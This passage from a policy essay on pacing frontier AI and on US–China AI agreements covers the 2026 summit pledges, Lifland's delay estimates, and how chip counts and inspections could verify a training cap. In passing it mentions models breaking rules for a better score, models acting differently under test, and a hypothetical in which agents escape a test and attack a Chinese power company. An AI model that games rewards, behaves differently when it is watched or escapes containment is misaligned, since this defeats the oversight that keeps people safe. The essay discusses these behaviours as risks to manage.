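China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while asking Washington to cut off China's supply of chips. These criticisms don't refute Trump, because Beijing could dislike the chip controls and still benefit from an American slowdown.

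A stronger version of Trump's objection is that mistakes would be hard to reverse. The government might overestimate its lead and notice too late, and Congress or the public might not let it speed up again. A smaller lead might also weaken its negotiating position. Noahpinion, an economics blog, argues that China is much more likely to cooperate on safety if America is comfortably ahead. These are good reasons to keep a large reserve and write the conditions for speeding up into law, but weaker reasons to refuse any slowdown, because America's advantage in chips would help it recover from a small mistake.

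### Too little to matter

People who want a full halt have the opposite complaint. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports most of Amodei's proposals but used a model of AI progress to estimate how much delay they would cause. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, looked at when AI could fully automate AI research and when it could do nearly all white-collar work. The figures are medians with wide uncertainty:

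| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day wait, required by law | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

He estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is a little low. The delay is short because researchers keep improving their methods while they wait, so the later training run produces a better model.

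If China didn't slow down at all, the legal waiting period could therefore use up all of a three-month lead, or about half of an eight-month one. Yet Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as America could without losing.

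Lifland would also rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than rely on Amodei's capability thresholds. Inspectors can count chips, whereas evaluators can't yet measure risk well enough to avoid disputes about whether a model's safety has kept up with its capabilities. But a cap is cruder, because it slows harmless research too.

Nobody knows how hard alignment will be, so nobody can yet say whether Lifland is right about the years. But he has found a weakness in Amodei's plan. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two. By Amodei's own estimate of the lead, and with a three-month reserve, America could gain three to nine months if China didn't slow, or six to eighteen if half of China's progress came from copying. Two years would require a larger lead, tighter chip controls or China's cooperation.

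### What the time has to buy

Amodei objected to the pause proposed in 2023 because he thought nobody could have used the extra time well. He compared studying that year's weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Today's models make a slowdown potentially useful, but only if companies use the time for safety work. Suppose a slowdown raises China's chance of winning by four percentage points, and a Chinese win would be half as bad as a catastrophe for everyone. The slowdown is then worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than two percentage points, and companies won't achieve that just by waiting.

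Security should come early, because a thief could wipe out the lead that makes the slowdown possible. Parekh reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and moved its most sensitive models to restricted computers. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, on top of dozens who had already moved. Safety work needs computing power as much as it needs staff. If a company caps its research and sells all the spare computing power to customers, its safety researchers gain time but no means to run larger experiments.

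The research should aim for results that outsiders can check. For example, developers could try to train models not to break rules for a better score, and evaluators could then test the models in situations the developers hadn't seen. Companies should publish the methods that work, and software makers should use the extra months to fix flaws.

The hardest case comes when America has used up its lead and the safety work isn't finished. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he also says democracies can't slow down by more than their lead. Under that limit, America would have to build the next model even if researchers still didn't know whether it was safe.

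## Agreements with the rival

An agreement with China would let America slow down for longer than its lead alone allows. The two governments first held official talks on AI in 2024. In 2026 they set up a new dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, but neither has agreed to slow down.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, less than two weeks after Amodei called for pacing. Both governments then announced, in almost the same words, a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The announcements differed mainly in the dialogue's name. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Xinhua's *China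 and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an "AI Dialogue" and mentions no change of name. It also reports that the two armed forces want to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

Trade officials are running much of the AI dialogue between the United States and China. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had already discussed AI during that month's trade talks, for the first time in that forum, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has led for the United States. Trade officials can bargain with tariffs, but they aren't the people who know most about controlling AI.

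Neither text defines an incident. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American side had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. The attack on Hugging Face might not have met that standard. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the public statements still didn't specify by mid-November who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

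The two governments also want different outcomes from the talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, as its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

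Before the next exchange, due in November, Bessent said he expected it to cover methods of testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said the two had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

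The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it mentions no military pledge. Neither account mentions the testing methods. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The pledge Bessent described covers much more, but it will be hard to hold China to a promise that only the American side has described.

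Neither account includes a limit on how fast anyone develops AI. At the September summit, Trump was still reluctant to add guardrails, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The American rule on remote computing took effect on the day the two presidents met. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

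### Why Beijing rejected a slowdown

China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay on 14 September. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper good governance of AI, as Chen reports.

The Chinese complaint that a slowdown would lock in America's lead is easy to dismiss as propaganda, but many kinds of slowdown really would. Suppose America's largest training runs use 100 units of computing power and China's use 10:

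| Rule | America | China | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 |
| Both cut by half | 50 | 5 | 10 to 1 |
| Same ceiling of 30 for both | 30 | 10, free to grow to 30 | 3 to 1, then none |
| Same ceiling of 10 for both | 10 | 10 | None |

An equal percentage cut would keep China in second place. A common ceiling would let it catch up, which Trump says he won't allow. Both deals could be described as "slow down together", but Beijing would refuse the first and Washington the second. A deal that both might accept would probably set limits somewhere in between, or compensate one side with chips or a share of the profits, for example.

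Frozen ratios have caused resentment before. In a 1922 treaty, Japan agreed to keep three tons of battleships for every five that America and Britain each kept. Many Japanese naval officers hated the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

Chinese commentators also distrust America's reasons for wanting talks. In July, after China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries, state media and commentators said Washington was asking for talks because it feared losing the race (Asia Times, 2026). They also predicted tighter American controls, which came with the remote computing rule. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States reportedly signed an AI declaration with nine other countries. China's foreign ministry replied that nobody should divide AI by ideology or form exclusive groups (Jiemian News, *All Parties Should Work Together on AI Development and Governance*,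 2026).

But China hasn't refused to cooperate. After an earlier Trump–Xi summit in May, a Fudan University assessment (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising". In Shenzhen, Xi asked for more coordination on safety. Beijing wants the two countries to talk about safety without slowing down, which is more or less Trump's position as well.

### Five kinds of agreement

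The possible agreements differ in how much each side must trust the other, or be able to check. This table runs from the least demanding to the most:

| Agreement | What each side must verify | How | What a cheat could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | That alerts are true and complete | Traces left by the attack, follow-up questions | Hides a failure, or learns where the other side is weak |
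| Shared safety research | That the methods work | Repeating the experiments | Takes the other side's results and gives nothing useful back |
| Common testing standards | That companies test their real best models | Inspectors, unseen tests, whistleblowers | Saves time, or keeps a stronger model untested |
| Limits on military uses | That a person really makes the decision | Observing exercises, checking records | Faster weapons in a war |
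| Caps on training | That nobody is secretly training something bigger | Chip counts, data-centre inspections, power use, whistleblowers | A lead, perhaps a decisive one |

An incident channel needs little trust because each side usually gains by using it honestly. Suppose American AI agents escape from a test and break into a Chinese power company. Chinese officials would see an attack from American computers and might conclude that the American government had ordered it. A quick warning could prevent retaliation and help the power company stop the agents.

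The warning helps only if somebody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart, who declined to talk. The channel therefore needs named people on duty and regular practice calls about trivial things. It also needs companies to tell their governments what happened, which they may not want to do. In *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), a University of Technology Sydney article, Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du point out that reporting a failure can make everyone safer, while the company that reports it bears the burden and may show attackers a weakness.

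### Which safety research to share

In the 1990s China asked the United States for help with the electronic locks that stop unauthorised people from setting off a nuclear weapon. Everyone is safer if all nuclear weapons have such locks. But the Clinton administration refused, because it thought China would learn too much about how American weapons worked.

Some AI safety research also makes AI more useful, so sharing it with a rival could help the rival compete. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a safety method that trains AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, so that it can learn goals that are hard to write down. The method later became one of the main ways to turn language models into commercial products. Anyone deciding what to share should ask whether a developer who cared nothing about safety would still want it.

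By that standard, the two countries could share a good deal:

- Descriptions of how models have misbehaved, such as breaking rules to get a better score or acting differently during tests.
- Methods for detecting this behaviour, as long as the tests themselves stay secret so that nobody can train a model to pass them.
- Ways of isolating a model from the internet while testing it, and of shutting down agents that escape.
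- Evidence that a safety method *doesn't* work, which saves the other side from relying on it.

Other work is harder to share. Better ways of grading a model's answers can make it more honest but also more capable, because developers use the grades to train it. Research into a model's inner workings might reveal deception, or show how to make the model cheaper to run. Tests for biological weapons skills can amount to a list of the steps a terrorist would need to learn. A company that explains how it protects its model weights helps anyone who wants to steal them.

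The two governments could start with the first group and review the rest case by case. Some capability would still leak, but an American government should be willing to lose a few days of its lead if Chinese developers become much less likely to lose control of a model. The agreement would be a bad one if the Chinese companies ignored the safety part, and America could find out only by testing their models.

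### Testing and military promises

American and British testers can already test many Chinese models without an agreement with Beijing, because the developers publish the weights. Both countries' institutes tested Kimi K3 this way. Chinese testers can't do the same with the best American models, whose weights are secret. A common standard would therefore require more from America. America could offer supervised access at an American site, or both countries could accept results from a third country's testers.

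Even with access, inspectors would have to know that they were testing the right model. A company could submit a weaker model and use a stronger one internally to develop the next. Employees would know about the stronger model, so protecting whistleblowers would help. But a Chinese engineer who reported a secret project to foreigners would take a great risk.

Limits on military AI are even harder to verify. A drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and an army could switch between them with a software update. A person can also be involved without deciding much. For example, an officer who approves 1,000 targets in an hour has 3.6 seconds for each. Observers could watch exercises and examine records, but no army would let a rival study its weapons software closely.

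The pledge may still be worth having for nuclear launch decisions. No leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake, so each country has a reason to keep it even if the other can't check. That reason is weaker for air defence or drone swarms, where the side that waits for a person to decide may lose.

### How good the checking has to be

For a cap on training, checking has to remove the temptation to cheat. In the RAND game with a shared cost of 1, a country gets 6 if both keep to the baseline, 7 if it accelerates alone and 5 if both accelerate. Let *d* be the chance that the other country finds out in time and accelerates too. Cheating is then worth

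7(1 − *d*) + 5*d* = 7 − 2*d*,

which is less than 6 when *d* is above 50 percent. If coming first were worth 20 instead of 10, the same calculation would require a 78 percent chance of detection. When the shared cost is 3, the game is a stag hunt and nobody gains by cheating, but each country still needs enough checking to be sure that the other sees it that way.

Large training runs are the easiest to detect. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which Biden's order required a report, would keep about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips busy for 90 days at 40 percent of their top speed. With cooling, the chips would use about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 37,000 American homes. Satellite images could reveal a site like that, but not whether the chips were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. A cheat could also divide the work among ten smaller sites.

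Counting chips would narrow the search for hidden training runs. Nvidia and Huawei shipped about 1.25 million AI chips to Chinese customers in the first half of 2026. If all of them were as good as an H100, someone could hide a run of 10²⁶ operations by diverting 2.6 percent of them, so inspectors would have to account for more than 97 percent. Many of the chips are weaker, so hiding the run would take more of them. However, smuggled chips wouldn't be on any list.

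Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips could occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The company would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors could rerun a small part of the training to see whether it led from one snapshot to the next. They wouldn't have to watch every calculation, but they would need to trust the chips, and both governments would worry that the snapshots might reveal secrets. Rendall and colleagues think advanced AI could help to monitor arms control agreements. It might compare power bills, shipping records and satellite pictures far faster than people can, though each government would want to use its own system.

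Better training methods are a bigger problem for a cap. Suppose they cut the computing power needed to train a given model by two-thirds every year. A project that needs 32,000 chips today would need fewer than 11,000 in a year and about 1,200 in three years, which would fit inside an ordinary office building. The two countries would have to keep lowering the cap, or limit research into better methods as well, which inspectors can't check by counting chips.

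### What older treaties suggest

In June 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control. Under its proposal, the Baruch Plan, a new authority would own or manage every dangerous step from uranium mining onwards. The authority would inspect all countries, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. America would give up its bombs only once all this was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and the controls worked out afterwards. During the talks, America tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

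The Baruch Plan asked the Soviet Union, which was behind, to open its mines and laboratories and stop its work on the bomb while the United States kept its weapons. Stalin was already building a bomb and might have rejected any plan, but these one-sided terms were a weakness. Aschenbrenner's proposal to win first and then offer terms has the same weakness, as do plans that ask China to slow down under tighter chip controls.

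The Biological Weapons Convention had the opposite problem from the atomic energy talks, where demanding complete control led to no agreement. Countries agreed to the convention in 1972 partly because it required so little of them. There were no inspections, and a country that suspected cheating could complain only to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union then broke the agreement, expanding its weapons programme in secret for years. Data centres are closer to the biological case in one respect, because the same equipment can serve a permitted purpose or a forbidden one.

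In the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Apart from some radioactive leaks from underground tests, they kept to it. Each side could detect banned tests from outside the other's territory, as American aircraft had done in 1949 when they picked up debris from the first Soviet test. Cheating would also have gained little, because both sides could go on testing underground. They had wanted to ban underground tests too, but left them out because they couldn't agree on inspections. The United States wanted seven a year, and the Soviet Union offered at most three.

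The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but didn't stop the arms race. Underground testing continued for decades, and China, which never signed, tested in the atmosphere until 1980. A similar AI treaty might ban the largest training runs, which are hard to hide, but allow smaller runs and research into better methods. Both countries would probably comply with it, but it might not slow the development of dangerous AI very much.

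### Cooperating without slowing down

Zhang and Du think the two governments should accept this limit. They believe the United States can benefit from cooperation without trusting China, sharing its frontier models or slowing down. Both countries want to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through third countries, shared software and supply chains. Bessent has similarly suggested that future talks could cover responses to uncontrollable AI agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons skills, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

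This is the most realistic proposal, because both presidents already say they want roughly this. It would help most with accidents that people can stop and with misunderstandings that might lead to war, and much less with a model that nobody can stop. A hotline call about such a model would come too late. If researchers need several more years to learn how to control superintelligence, sharing their results might speed up the work but wouldn't make the companies wait for it.

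Two plans from 2026 are more ambitious. The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a global convention to govern an intelligence explosion. Involving the whole world would address China's complaint about exclusive groups, but it would face Kratsios's objection to global governance. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, favours a slowdown negotiated between the United States and China. That would address loss of control more directly, but it would depend on limits that are hard to verify, and on both presidents being more worried about that danger than about each other.

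Supporters of these plans can reply that political will sometimes changes quickly. The test ban came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and a serious AI accident might have a similar effect. But negotiators in 1963 already had the aircraft and sensors that made a treaty possible. After an AI accident, negotiators trying to agree on a training cap within a few weeks would have no list of who owned which chips, no trained inspectors and no tested way to look inside a data centre.

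The two governments could build these things now without slowing anyone down, starting by registering advanced chips as they leave the factory. China would be reluctant to reveal how many chips Huawei makes, and America would be reluctant to let China see where American chips go, so each might begin by keeping a private register that it could open later. At the rate of early 2026, Chinese customers receive about 200,000 AI chips a month, and inspectors would have to trace any that nobody had registered.
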